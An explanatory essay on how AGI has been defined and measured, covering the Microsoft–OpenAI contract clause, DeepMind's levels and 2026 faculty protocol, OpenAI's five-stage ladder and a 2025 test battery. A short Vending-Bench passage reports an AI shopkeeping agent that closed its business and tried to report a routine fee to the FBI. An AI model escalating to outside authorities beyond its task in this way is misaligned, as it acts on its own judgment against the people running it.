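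It is unclear what happened to the profit figure. According to GeekWire, the new deal removed the caps on Microsoft's returns. The reported threshold was the maximum those caps allowed, so it could no longer be defined that way. The companies may have kept $100 billion as a fixed number, rewritten the condition or dropped it. In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, they said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it were unchanged. The statement didn't include the definition, so it was little help in working out what evidence would persuade the panel.

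### April 2026: fixed dates

Two months later the companies changed the terms again. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would pay Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence to models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Directions on Microsoft (2026), like Willison, took the quoted phrase to mean that the AGI condition was gone. GeekWire reported that the companies had removed the clause that could have cut Microsoft off from future models.

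The amount OpenAI owes Microsoft now depends on fixed dates and OpenAI's revenue. The Information put the cap at $38 billion, which OpenAI would reach after $190 billion of revenue at the 20% rate. Accountants might disagree about what counts as revenue, but neither company has to show that a system is or isn't AGI. Greg Brockman, who wrote the 2019 announcement, discussed AGI publicly again in September 2026, but his statements could no longer change these payments.

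OpenAI and Microsoft chose fixed dates over the charter's wording, a profit figure and an expert panel. It is easy to settle whether a date has passed, but a date doesn't measure anything about AI. Both companies had excellent lawyers and far better access to OpenAI's systems than any outsider, so their choice is good evidence that none of the other rules was precise enough for them to rely on with so much money at stake.

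The move to fixed dates is weaker evidence that no definition of AGI could have worked. The companies were also bargaining over other things, including OpenAI's freedom to sell through other cloud providers. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and an uncertain claim on a fifth of its revenue would have made the company harder to value. A precise definition would have ended the argument over whether OpenAI had reached AGI, but only a fixed date could also spare investors from having to guess when it would.

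The timing also fits the idea that vague wording does little harm until systems get close to AGI. Reuters suggests the clause was probably an easy concession for Microsoft in 2019, when AGI seemed remote. After the October 2025 agreement, Altman told CNBC that AGI was now a "near-term thing", so OpenAI was no longer making deals that end when it arrives. The term may still appear in OpenAI's contracts, though. The Information reported that part of Amazon's investment in OpenAI's $110 billion funding round in early 2026 could depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI.

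## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI and its 2026 measurement protocol

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft classified a technology as either AGI or "pre-AGI". In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead proposed a scale that rates a system by its performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and its generality (how wide a range of tasks it can do that well). A chess program may beat every human player and still have almost no generality.

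### The levels

The scale has six levels of performance. A system at each level can be general or narrow, and a narrow system handles one task or a clearly defined set of tasks.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online jobs |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
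| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

A system at the 90th percentile does better than 90% of the people in the comparison group. From the Competent level upwards, that group is adults with the relevant skill. For example, a system's English writing is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. A system must reach a level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks to get a general rating at that level. These include metacognitive tasks, which involve managing one's own thinking, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.

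For general systems, levels 1 to 4 are all called AGI, from Emerging AGI to Exceptional AGI, and level 5 is artificial superintelligence. Someone who asks whether a system is AGI therefore has to say which level they mean. Morris and colleagues consider Competent AGI the closest match for most earlier definitions, including Legg's. They place Agüera y Arcas's view, that language models are already AGI, at Emerging, and OpenAI's charter definition at Exceptional. The charter's placement is debatable, because a system at the 60th percentile of skilled workers in most paid tasks would be only Competent, yet it would do those tasks better than the typical worker, which is one reading of the charter's "outperform humans".

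The scale rests on six principles. A definition of AGI should concern what a system can do rather than how it does it, and should require both generality and performance. It should cover mental tasks, including metacognitive ones, but not physical ones. It should require a system to demonstrate ability, but not to be deployed. The tasks should resemble things people value in real life, even when that makes them harder to score. The definition should mark stages on the way to AGI rather than a single endpoint, much as engineers grade self-driving cars.

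In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that chatbots such as ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2 were Competent at some tasks, including short essays and simple coding. The chatbots were still Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so their overall rating was Emerging AGI. Morris and colleagues estimated these ratings and call them approximate. The paper's September 2025 revision renames level 4, originally "Virtuoso", but keeps the 2023 ratings.

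Morris and colleagues used the wrong comparison group for one of those estimates. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people can draw. But the scale requires a comparison with people who have the skill, and illustrators draw much better than most people. Morris and colleagues add that DALL-E 2 might be only Competent in practice, because most users couldn't write the prompts that produced its best pictures. Its level could therefore depend on who wrote the prompt.

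### What counts as "most" tasks

A hypothetical system is tested on ten tasks and scores at these percentiles of skilled adults: 97, 95, 92, 90, 88, 70, 55, 52, 40 and 20. On its two worst tasks, it still does better than an unskilled person.

The system reaches the 50th percentile on eight tasks and the 90th on four. If "most" means more than half, a level requires six of the ten tasks, so the system is Competent but not Expert. If "most" means nine in ten, the system falls one task short of Competent and is only Emerging.

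More generally, if a system must reach a level on a share *q* of *n* tasks, its level depends only on its *k*th-best result, where *k* is *qn* rounded up to a whole number. When *q* is 0.9, that is the ninth-best result, at the 40th percentile. When *q* is 0.8, it is the eighth-best, at the 52nd percentile, which makes the system Competent by two points. The four results in the nineties don't affect the level in either case.

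Morris and colleagues give some support to both readings. They define a level by performance on "most" tasks, and would accept a system that passes "the majority" of a future benchmark. But they expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too and people still count as generally intelligent. They decline to name a figure and call the question open.

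Morris and colleagues also leave open whether some tasks should be compulsory. Suppose the task on which the system scores at the 20th percentile is learning an unfamiliar skill. They describe that ability as essential to generality, so someone could reasonably refuse the system a Competent rating even though it passes eight tasks in ten. They also write that to show a system is not AGI at a given level, it is enough to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. A critic who applies that test to the learning task and a supporter who counts the eight passes could both quote the paper.

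As with the charter's "most", the verdict also depends on how the list divides the tasks. Suppose the testers split each of the system's four best tasks in two, so that "writing" becomes "writing letters" and "writing reports", and the system does equally well on both halves. It now reaches the 90th percentile on eight tasks out of fourteen, which is more than half, so its rating rises from Competent to Expert even though the system hasn't changed.

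Morris and colleagues acknowledge that "unambiguous classification" needs a standardised benchmark, but they don't supply one. They consider the job too complex for one group and want people from other organisations and disciplines to help choose the tasks. Until that benchmark exists, the levels give a clear threshold for each task and a rough reference population, but no list of tasks and no rule for aggregating results. The scale therefore can't settle whether a system has reached a level. It is still useful for describing systems, because "Expert at coding, Emerging at learning" is more informative than "AGI" or "not AGI". Morris and colleagues suggest that developers include such descriptions in their models' documentation.

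### Whether a changing test can date a crossing

Nobody can list everything a general intelligence could do, so Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" with an agreed procedure for adding tasks. This has an advantage over a fixed test, which developers can train for. If testers keep inventing tasks and a system keeps passing them, whatever it still fails is probably too specialised to matter.

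The disadvantage is that a changing test can't easily show when a system crossed a threshold. If "most" means more than half, the ten-task system from the earlier example is Competent with eight passes. If the testers add six tasks the next year and it fails them all, it has passed eight of sixteen, exactly half, and is no longer Competent. People could then disagree about whether the system reached the level and lost it, or whether the earlier test was too easy and the system never reached the level.

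New tasks are also likely to be hard for AI, because testers learn little from tasks that every system passes. In *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, Kelly (2026) announced Google DeepMind's November 2026 release of Humanity's First Exam, a reliability test of 544 simple questions. People can also enter a public contest, open until 15 December, by submitting everyday questions that current models still get wrong. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that winning entries should help shape later versions. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but if an AGI benchmark grew this way, a system's pass rate would be a poor estimate of the share of all tasks it could do, because testers would have picked the new tasks for their difficulty.

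Replacing a test with a harder version can lower scores even if AI systems have not got worse. This happened with ARC-AGI, a series of tests built from abstract reasoning puzzles. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles, and the top score in the 2024 contest was 53.5%. In 2025 the organisers switched to a second, harder version, and the winning team scored 24%, close to the 2020 result.

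One remedy is to run old systems on the new test, but this is often impossible. Kang and Aaron, who work on evaluations at Kaggle, Google's platform for data science contests, point out in *Agentic Evaluations at Scale* (2026) that companies withdraw old models. Even when a model's online address still works, testers may not know which model is answering. Testers can also keep some private tasks in every version of the test. Statisticians can then use item response theory, which estimates task difficulty and test-taker ability together, to put results from different versions on one scale.

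People's performance may change too. Morris and colleagues ask whether the humans in the comparison should be allowed to use tools, including AI. Sometimes they should. For example, it makes more sense to compare a self-driving car's safety with that of a person driving with modern safety features than without them. But if people can use the latest AI, their scores rise as AI improves, and the 50th percentile may be harder for a system to reach next year than this year.

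With a living benchmark, the date a system reaches a level holds only for a particular version and a particular group of people. A contract could use such a date if it named the version in advance, but the parties would then give up the protection that new tasks offer against a system trained to pass the old ones.

### Ten faculties and a profile

In March 2026 a Google DeepMind team that included Morris and Legg returned to the problem of measurement in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The paper draws on research into human thinking to divide general intelligence into ten faculties. The team regards two of these as composites that draw on several of the others.

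| Faculty | One ability it includes |
|---|---|
| Perception | Counting the objects in a picture |
| Generation | Producing text, speech or actions on a computer |
| Attention | Ignoring distractions |
| Learning | Picking up a skill by watching someone |
| Memory | Remembering to buy milk on reaching the shop |
| Reasoning | Drawing a conclusion from a set of premises |
| Metacognition | Estimating how likely an answer is to be right |
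| Executive functions | Planning a series of steps towards a goal |
| Problem solving | Spotting a pattern and applying it to a new problem |
| Social cognition | Working out what another person believes |

In the protocol's three stages, testers give the AI system many tasks for each faculty, give a large sample of people the same tasks, and calculate the percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty. The ten percentages form the system's cognitive profile.

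Each task should target a particular ability, and the tasks should vary in format and in how hard people find them. Testers should keep the tasks private so that no system has seen the answers in training, and an independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results. The people tested should get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI.

These tasks are further from ordinary life than the ones Morris and colleagues had in mind in 2023, when they called for tasks that people value and warned that tests designed for humans may not be valid for machines. A task that isolates attention can help explain why a system fails, but nobody would pay for it or enjoy it. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing systems on real work as well, and accept that researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to performance outside the lab. They have good theoretical reasons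 to expect a link, for instance that a system unable to plan will struggle with long projects. But nobody yet knows how much practical difference a move from the 45th to the 55th percentile in attention would make.

Burnell and colleagues set no threshold for AGI. They describe three hypothetical systems:

- One scores below the human median on at least one faculty. They say it has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle in some real situations.
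- One scores above the median on all ten, and will probably do well in many.
- One reaches the 99th percentile on all ten, and can match almost anyone in the sample on any faculty.

They don't call any of these systems AGI, and they want even the strongest to get further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions. The only minimum they set is for reading, where an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it.

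The 2026 paper is firmer about what would rule a system out. According to the paper, a system that lags behind humans in even one faculty clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence. This is much stricter than a rule based on "most" tasks. If the ten percentiles from the earlier example were results on the ten faculties, two would be below the median. A system with those results could be Competent AGI on the 2023 scale but significantly weak on the 2026 one.

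Requiring a system to be above the human median on all ten faculties is also stricter than it looks, because most people would fail. Suppose that people's scores on every faculty follow a bell curve and that any two faculties have a correlation of 0.5, so people who are good at one tend to be good at the others. Then only one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, it would be one in 1,024. The typical person is below the median at something, and Morris and colleagues were right that this doesn't stop people from being generally intelligent. A system that met the standard would therefore be more evenly capable than most of the people it was compared with, though that might be a sensible requirement for AGI.

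A profile avoids combining ten faculties into one score, but each faculty still needs its own score. Burnell and colleagues suggest either adding up the results of a faculty's tasks or using a statistical model such as item response theory. The choice could determine whether a system scores above or below the median. Memory, for example, covers both knowledge of facts and recall of particular events. A system that knows more facts than anyone but forgets what happened yesterday could score well above or well below the median, depending on how much each part counts.

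Generation raises a similar question, because it includes control of a body or a robot. Morris and colleagues had excluded physical tasks. If testers count motor control towards the score, a chatbot with no body has a serious weakness, possibly its only one.

An AI system can also give very different answers when it repeats the same task, so Burnell and colleagues want testers to report how uncertain each score is. Suppose a system scores at the 53rd percentile in learning, plus or minus six points. The test then can't show whether the system is above the median, so it belongs with neither the first nor the second hypothetical system.

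The 2026 protocol would test a whole system, including its built-in tools, rather than the model alone, because companies often don't disclose how their products work inside and results for the bare model wouldn't show how the product performs. The drawback is that a model then seems more intelligent when somebody improves the software around it. Kang and Aaron describe a case in which a company objected to its model's results on a test that Kaggle had published with a rival. The company got much better results when it reran the test with compaction switched on, a feature that condenses earlier parts of a long task so that the model can keep working. Kaggle hadn't used compaction for any model.

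Tools can also change what a task measures. If a system can look up a historical date online, the task tests search rather than memory. Burnell and colleagues ask testers to give people at least the same tools as the system, which makes the comparison fair, but a task that allows a search engine still doesn't test memory.

### From skilled adults to all adults

The 2026 protocol also changes the comparison group. Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, while Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (high school in the United States). The contest announcement by Burnell and Kelly (2026), also titled *Measuring progress toward AGI*, mentions a representative sample of adults but not the education requirement.

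This can change a percentile a lot. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 adults can program, and that a system writes better programs than 40 of those 100. It is at the 40th percentile of programmers, which is below Competent. But it also beats the 900 adults who can't program, so it beats 940 of the 1,000 and is at the 94th percentile of all adults.

If a system beats everyone who lacks a skill, its percentile among all adults is

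*P*ₐₗₗ = (1 − *s*) + *s* × *P*ₛₖᵢₗₗₑ𝒹

where *s* is the share of adults who have the skill and both percentiles are written as fractions. When *s* is 0.1, a system at the median of skilled people is at the 95th percentile of all adults, and one at the 90th percentile of skilled people is at the 99th. If every task in the ten-task example needed a skill that only a tenth of adults have, the system's worst result would rise from the 20th percentile to the 92nd. It would then beat at least 90% of people on every task, and the argument over "most" would disappear.

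The education requirement has the opposite effect, but a weaker one. If 200 of 1,000 adults left school early, and a system beats those 200 and 480 of the other 800, it is at the 68th percentile of all adults and the 60th percentile of the other 800.

For many of the abilities Burnell and colleagues list, the change makes little difference, since nearly everyone can pay attention, remember events and guess what other people think. But the list also includes legal and medical knowledge under memory, writing code under generation, and scientific discovery under problem solving. Most people in a representative sample would do badly on these, so a system with only a beginner's grasp could reach a high percentile.

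Which group is better depends on the purpose. A company that wants to replace its programmers needs to know how a system compares with programmers. A representative sample is better for testing whether a system covers the normal range of human abilities. A percentile is ambiguous unless the group is named, because the "90th percentile" in the 2023 paper is a much higher standard for a specialised skill than the same figure in the 2026 one.

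### What the Kaggle competition produced

Burnell and colleagues found that much of their list lacked good tests, and that many of the best existing tests were public. On 17 March 2026 Google DeepMind and Kaggle opened a contest to fill the widest gaps, in learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. According to Burnell and Kelly, the prizes came to $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the two best entries per faculty and $25,000 for each of the four best overall. Entrants had a month to design a test and could try it on leading models.

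Turn Bench, which won a prize for executive functions, consists of simple turn-based games whose goals or rules can change partway through. In one set, the player can gather resources by hand or spend several turns building a farm that produces them. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by one of the benchmark's creators, describes a game in which Anthropic's small Claude Haiku model had spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. The model wrote that this was "a critical mistake", then wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building. This looks like a failure of cognitive flexibility, one of the abilities in the 2026 list.

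Five people tried the games and found them easy. This suggests that the models' failures weren't caused by impossible tasks, but five people are far too few for a percentile, because a system's position in a group that small can move only in steps of 20 points. The same creator doubts that high scores on Turn Bench would carry over to practical work, and says a different prompt might have improved the models' play.

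Another entrant had models draw up staff rotas, as described in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026). A standard optimisation program can calculate the best possible rota, so each model is scored from 0 to 100 on how close it comes. The average fell from 81.5 on small rotas to 28.6 on large ones. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 53.8 on the large ones. This measures planning precisely and doesn't depend on graders' judgement. But it compares models with the best possible rota and not with people, who might do far worse on a rota with thousands of places to fill. The score can't go into a cognitive profile until a sample of people has been given the same rotas.

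One of the $25,000 prizes went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty, according to nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*. The article also reports complaints on the forum Hacker News that AI had obviously written another winning entry. nocode.tech covers tools for building software without code and uses the story to promote some of them, so its article is weak evidence about the quality of the judging. Even if AI did write the entry, the test could still be sound. Before the results came out, Kang and Aaron said that judging originality still takes human experts, and that getting them to agree takes further work.

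The contest produced new tests for some of the faculties, but these are only the first stage of the protocol. Somebody still has to audit them, keep enough of the tasks private and collect results from a large representative sample of people.

### Profiles of real models

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full ten-faculty profile of a real model. The three profiles in the paper by Burnell and colleagues compare invented systems with an invented human sample.

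Other researchers have produced partial profiles with different lists of abilities. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) used the approach of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard intelligence test with published norms for people. The models scored at or above the 98th percentile on verbal comprehension and working memory, but below the 1st on perceptual reasoning, which involves tasks such as completing visual patterns. Averaging 98, 98 and 1 gives about 66, which would hide the weakness that the profile shows and suggest that the models are somewhat better than the typical person at everything.

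*AwarenessBench* (2026) compared language models with several groups of people who had at least a secondary education, which is close to the sample that Burnell and colleagues want. The best models matched people on many mental functions and sometimes beat them, but they lagged in metacognition and self-awareness. The gap between the highest and lowest function scores averaged 45.27 points for the models and 9.44 for the human groups. Averaging over many people smooths out individual strengths and weaknesses, which may explain part of this difference. One person's scores would probably vary more across functions than a group's, though perhaps not as much as a model's.

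Humanity's First Exam comes closer to the protocol in one way, because Google DeepMind keeps 432 of its 544 questions private. It tests 20 basic capabilities with sets of four closely related questions, such as naming the colours of certain letters in a picture of a neon sign. The published scores are percentages of correct answers, so they don't show how the models rank against people either. According to Rojas, the five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single attempt. The same five averaged 85.6% when they had to answer all four questions in a set correctly across repeated attempts.

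Morris and colleagues had already argued that a system that can do mathematics, but not reliably, doesn't perform well enough to count as AGI. They didn't specify how reliable it has to be, and on this exam, changing the required reliability shifts the leading models' scores by more than ten points. Mistakes in reading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so models were still weak at vision in November, even on questions chosen for being easy.

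## OpenAI's five-stage ladder

In July 2024, eight months after Google DeepMind's researchers first published their levels, OpenAI's leaders presented their own scale at a company meeting. Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* made it public two days later, with details from a company spokesperson. Executives and other senior leaders had drawn up the scale, which they considered a work in progress and might change after hearing from employees, investors and the board.

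The scale has five stages, and there are at least three published sets of descriptions of them. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* lists the shortest, which come from an OpenAI document, and Bloomberg's article has fuller ones. Sam Altman gave a third set that November in Y Combinator's *How To Build The Future* (2024), when the start-up investor Garry Tan interviewed him.

| Stage | OpenAI's document | Bloomberg | Altman, November 2024 |
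|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Chatbots | "AI with conversational language" | Can talk with people in ordinary language | Chatbots |
| 2: Reasoners | "human-level problem-solving" | Does basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate-level education and no tools | Reasoning systems such as o1 |
| 3: Agents | "systems that can take actions" | Can spend several days taking actions for a user | Does longer tasks, asking people for help when necessary |
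| 4: Innovators | "AI that can aid in invention" | Can come up with new innovations | Works like a scientist on something poorly understood, over a long period |
| 5: Organizations | "AI that can do the work of an organization" | The same | Does what stage four does, at the scale of a whole company |

OpenAI published no test or pass mark for any stage, and only stage two includes a human comparison. The result of that comparison depends on the field, since someone with a doctorate in Roman history might fail a basic physics problem. In Bloomberg's wording, the person has no tools, while the report in The Decoder can be read as saying that the AI has none. Axios suspected that "human-level problem solving" would be as hard to specify as AGI itself.

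OpenAI didn't label any stage AGI. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked whether AGI would arrive at stage four, at stage five, or at a stage six that OpenAI hadn't announced. The Decoder equated stage five with the charter's AGI, but an AI could meet one definition without meeting the other. It might do most jobs better than people but be unable to coordinate them into a working company, or it might run a small company but be useless at most other work. Altman said that "you can find people that would call each of those AGI" (quoted in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*).

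The omission was at least convenient because, as Goldman pointed out, Microsoft's licence at the time covered only "pre-AGI" technology. A stage called "AGI" would have raised the question of whether reaching it ended Microsoft's rights.

### Which stages OpenAI says it has reached

At the July 2024 meeting, executives told staff that OpenAI was at stage one and close to stage two. They also demonstrated a research project using GPT-4. A person familiar with the discussion told Bloomberg that OpenAI thought the project showed some new skills resembling human reasoning. Outsiders could not examine the project.

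That September OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Altman soon placed it at stage two and expected stage three to follow quickly, according to Maginative's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's o1 Models Will Accelerate the Path*. In November he told Tan, "We think we got there", referring to stage two. He cited no test result in that conversation, but OpenAI had reported in its launch post, *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), that o1 outscored experts with doctorates on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. OpenAI cautioned that this did not make o1 more capable than such an expert in every respect.

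Altman was more tentative about stage three. In January 2025 OpenAI launched Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, and he called it "the beginning of our step into Agents Level 3", according to GoTranscript's transcript, *Introducing Operator* (2025). The evidence was a live demonstration and two test scores. In the demonstration, Operator filled a grocery basket and tried to book a restaurant table for 7 p.m. It first offered 7:45, but someone else took that table, and it then offered 8:15. On OSWorld, a test of using ordinary computer operating systems, its underlying model scored 38.1%, compared with 72.4% for people. On WebArena, a similar test with websites, it scored 58.1%, also below people.

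This is reasonable evidence for "systems that can take actions", and Altman claimed only that it was a beginning. It falls far short of the "several days" in Bloomberg's account. One presenter joked that he had finished his errands for the week in about 15 minutes, but Operator had repeatedly stopped in that time to ask him for confirmation or a login.

The several-days wording is also a strange test, because it refers to how long the AI works rather than how much it gets done. Read literally, it excludes an agent that finishes a three-day job in 20 minutes but includes one that works for a week without making progress.

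OpenAI does not appear to have announced that it has reached stage four or five.

### From stages to an automated researcher

Altman said in November 2024 that asking whether a system is AGI had become "too coarse as we get closer", as quoted by Newsio (2025), and he had promoted the stages as a better alternative. A year later OpenAI's leaders were using a different measure. The Decoder reported that in October 2025 the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented targets of an AI with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028.

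OpenAI's main 2026 statements of its plans do not mention the ladder. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) lists three goals: an automated AI researcher, a faster-growing economy and a "personal AGI" for everyone. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, OpenAI announced that it had reached the intern target, again without mentioning a stage. OpenAI may never have formally withdrawn the ladder, but it now measures progress by dated targets instead. The yes-or-no question of whether AGI has been reached has also returned. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

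The intern target is more precise than any stage on the ladder. By OpenAI's definition, an intern can do clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, which measures how much they used agents but not how well the agents performed. It reported that success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July, for both short and long tasks.

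Even so, two people could accept all these figures and disagree about whether OpenAI has its intern. OpenAI doesn't give a minimum success rate or a limit on how much help an intern may have. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half had needed at least one human intervention, and those tasks are much shorter than the few days of work expected of the intern.

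The 2028 target has already changed. The Decoder's report from October 2025 describes the target as an AI researcher able to run independent projects. By June 2026, Altman and Pachocki were writing that AI might do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by the target date, alongside its staff. OpenAI could meet the second version in March 2028 without meeting the first.

### Innovators and the mathematics of 2026

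"Aid in invention" is a very low standard, which even software that isn't AI can meet. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used an ordinary computer program to check the many cases in their proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ.

Altman and Tan discussed an AI example, software that a start-up called Camfer had built at a hackathon for o1. It kept revising the cross-section of an aircraft wing, from one that wouldn't fly to one with competitive lift. Tan said this sounded like level four. Altman didn't claim that OpenAI had reached level four, but he said he had expected the jump from three to four to be much harder and to need new ideas. That demonstration and a few others had convinced him that people could get "a huge amount of innovation" out of existing models by using them creatively.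 On the short wording, OpenAI's technology had arguably reached stage four two months before Operator began the step into stage three.

Bloomberg's version, in which the AI comes up with the innovation, asks for more. Something had met it in a narrow way before the ladder existed. In December 2023 Google DeepMind announced that FunSearch, which has a language model write and improve short programs, had found a larger cap set in eight dimensions than mathematicians knew of. (A cap set is a collection of points with no three in a line.)

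The 2026 results are far more impressive. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version that the proof-checking program Lean can verify. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

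A proof is either correct or it isn't, so judging it doesn't require trusting a panel of graders. People could still dispute whether the word "innovation" covers a theorem, and patent offices generally don't treat one as an invention. That seems a poor reason to deny the stage to a system that solved problems experts had failed to solve for decades.

A better objection is that the two proofs don't show that AI can choose its own research questions. Altman compared stage four to a scientist who explores something poorly understood until it makes sense, and much of that work is finding the right question. Erdős had already supplied the question about unit distances, and Subhash Khot posed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002, so the proofs show that AI can answer famous, precisely stated questions with new ideas. OpenAI's account of its own research doesn't settle whether AI can choose the questions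 either. People there still set the priorities, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, but that may reflect what staff asked for.

### Organizations and AI shopkeepers

Altman called stage five "slightly amorphous". Doing the work of "an organization" could mean doing the work of one particular organisation, such as a two-person window-cleaning firm, or of any organisation a sceptic names, such as a hospital. The best-known experiments involve small organisations.

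In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gave language models $500 and a simulated vending machine to run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished its five runs with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory, while the one person who tried the task finished with $844. But the model was unreliable. In its worst run it lost money, finishing with $476. In another, it decided to close the business, noticed that it was still being charged the $2 daily fee, and tried to report this to the FBI as a crime.

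*Project Vend* (2025) describes how Anthropic and Andon Labs then tried a real shop, a small fridge and some baskets in Anthropic's San Francisco office. For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people restocked the shop. Claude sold tungsten cubes at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a drink that sold online for $15, it said it would keep the request in mind. The value of the business fell from about $1,000 to below $800.

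In a second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, newer Claude models had better tools and a second agent as chief executive. Loss-making weeks mostly disappeared. But the agents were going to fix a price in advance for a large delivery of onions, until an employee pointed out that US law has banned onion futures since 1958.

These models are now old, so their mistakes are a poor guide to how a current system would do. The experiments are more useful for showing that a test of stage five would have to specify how long the business must survive, whether it must make a profit, and who does the physical work. The test would also have to specify whether a single vending machine counts as an organisation, since looking after one is a small part of somebody's job in most offices.

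Soon after Bloomberg's report, the policy researcher David Manheim argued that the upper stages describe superintelligence rather than the "human-level" AI in the headline. Using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's categories, he said that an AI that produces innovations people have not could be a quality superintelligence, a mind vastly smarter than a human one. An AI that replaces a whole organisation could be a collective superintelligence, which gets its superior performance by combining many smaller intelligences. Manheim thought even stage two might qualify as a speed superintelligence, since a system that reasons as well as a person with a doctorate would also reason much faster.

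The criticism is strongest for stage five, if the organisation is large. No single person can do the work of a car manufacturer, so an AI that could would be well beyond human level in the ordinary sense. The criticism is weaker for stage four. Human inventors regularly innovate without being vastly smarter than other people, and Manheim noted that "vastly" is hard to quantify. He also allowed that OpenAI might mean systems only as capable as existing people and organisations. Because the ladder specifies no reference population, readers can take stage five to mean an AI that can run a shop or one more capable than any human institution.

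### Different abilities, not degrees of one

OpenAI's stages don't build on one another as the levels on Google DeepMind's scale do, where a system at the 90th percentile on a task has necessarily passed the 50th. Manheim pointed out that many organisations run grocery shops or taxi fleets without employing anyone with a doctorate, so an AI could do their work and fail stage two. An AI that proves theorems might be bad at booking a table. He concluded that the stages are distinct applications or outcomes that an AI need not reach in order.

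OpenAI has not published a rule for placing a system that passes a higher stage but fails a lower one, although such systems are common. Suppose a system converses, reasons at the required level and produces new inventions, but loses track of any job that lasts more than an hour. It passes stages one, two and four but fails stage three. The system is at stage four if its stage is the highest one it passes, but at stage two if it must also pass every stage below.

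The first three stages arrived in the expected order at OpenAI, with ChatGPT in 2022, o1 in September 2024 and Operator in January 2025. This is only weak evidence that the order is natural, because OpenAI both wrote the ladder and chose what to build next, and it was already demonstrating a reasoning project when it presented the ladder. Altman called the order "our best guess roughly".

As a rough public description, the ladder has advantages over the single term AGI. It fits in five lines, needs no statistics, and separates abilities that matter to people in different ways. Someone who hears that a product has moved from stage two to stage three learns that it may now take actions for them, such as spending their money, as well as answer their questions.

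## The 2025 test battery: how the AGI score is computed

OpenAI published no test for any stage of its ladder, but in October 2025, 33 researchers published a definition of AGI with tasks for dozens of separate abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) describes AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a "well-educated adult". A tester awards an AI system points for each ability and adds them up to a score between 0% and 100%, where 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

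The lead author, Dan Hendrycks, runs the Center for AI Safety, which also helped create the Remote Labor Index. His co-authors include the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models. The psychologist Kevin McGrew, also a co-author, helped develop the theory of intelligence behind the tests.

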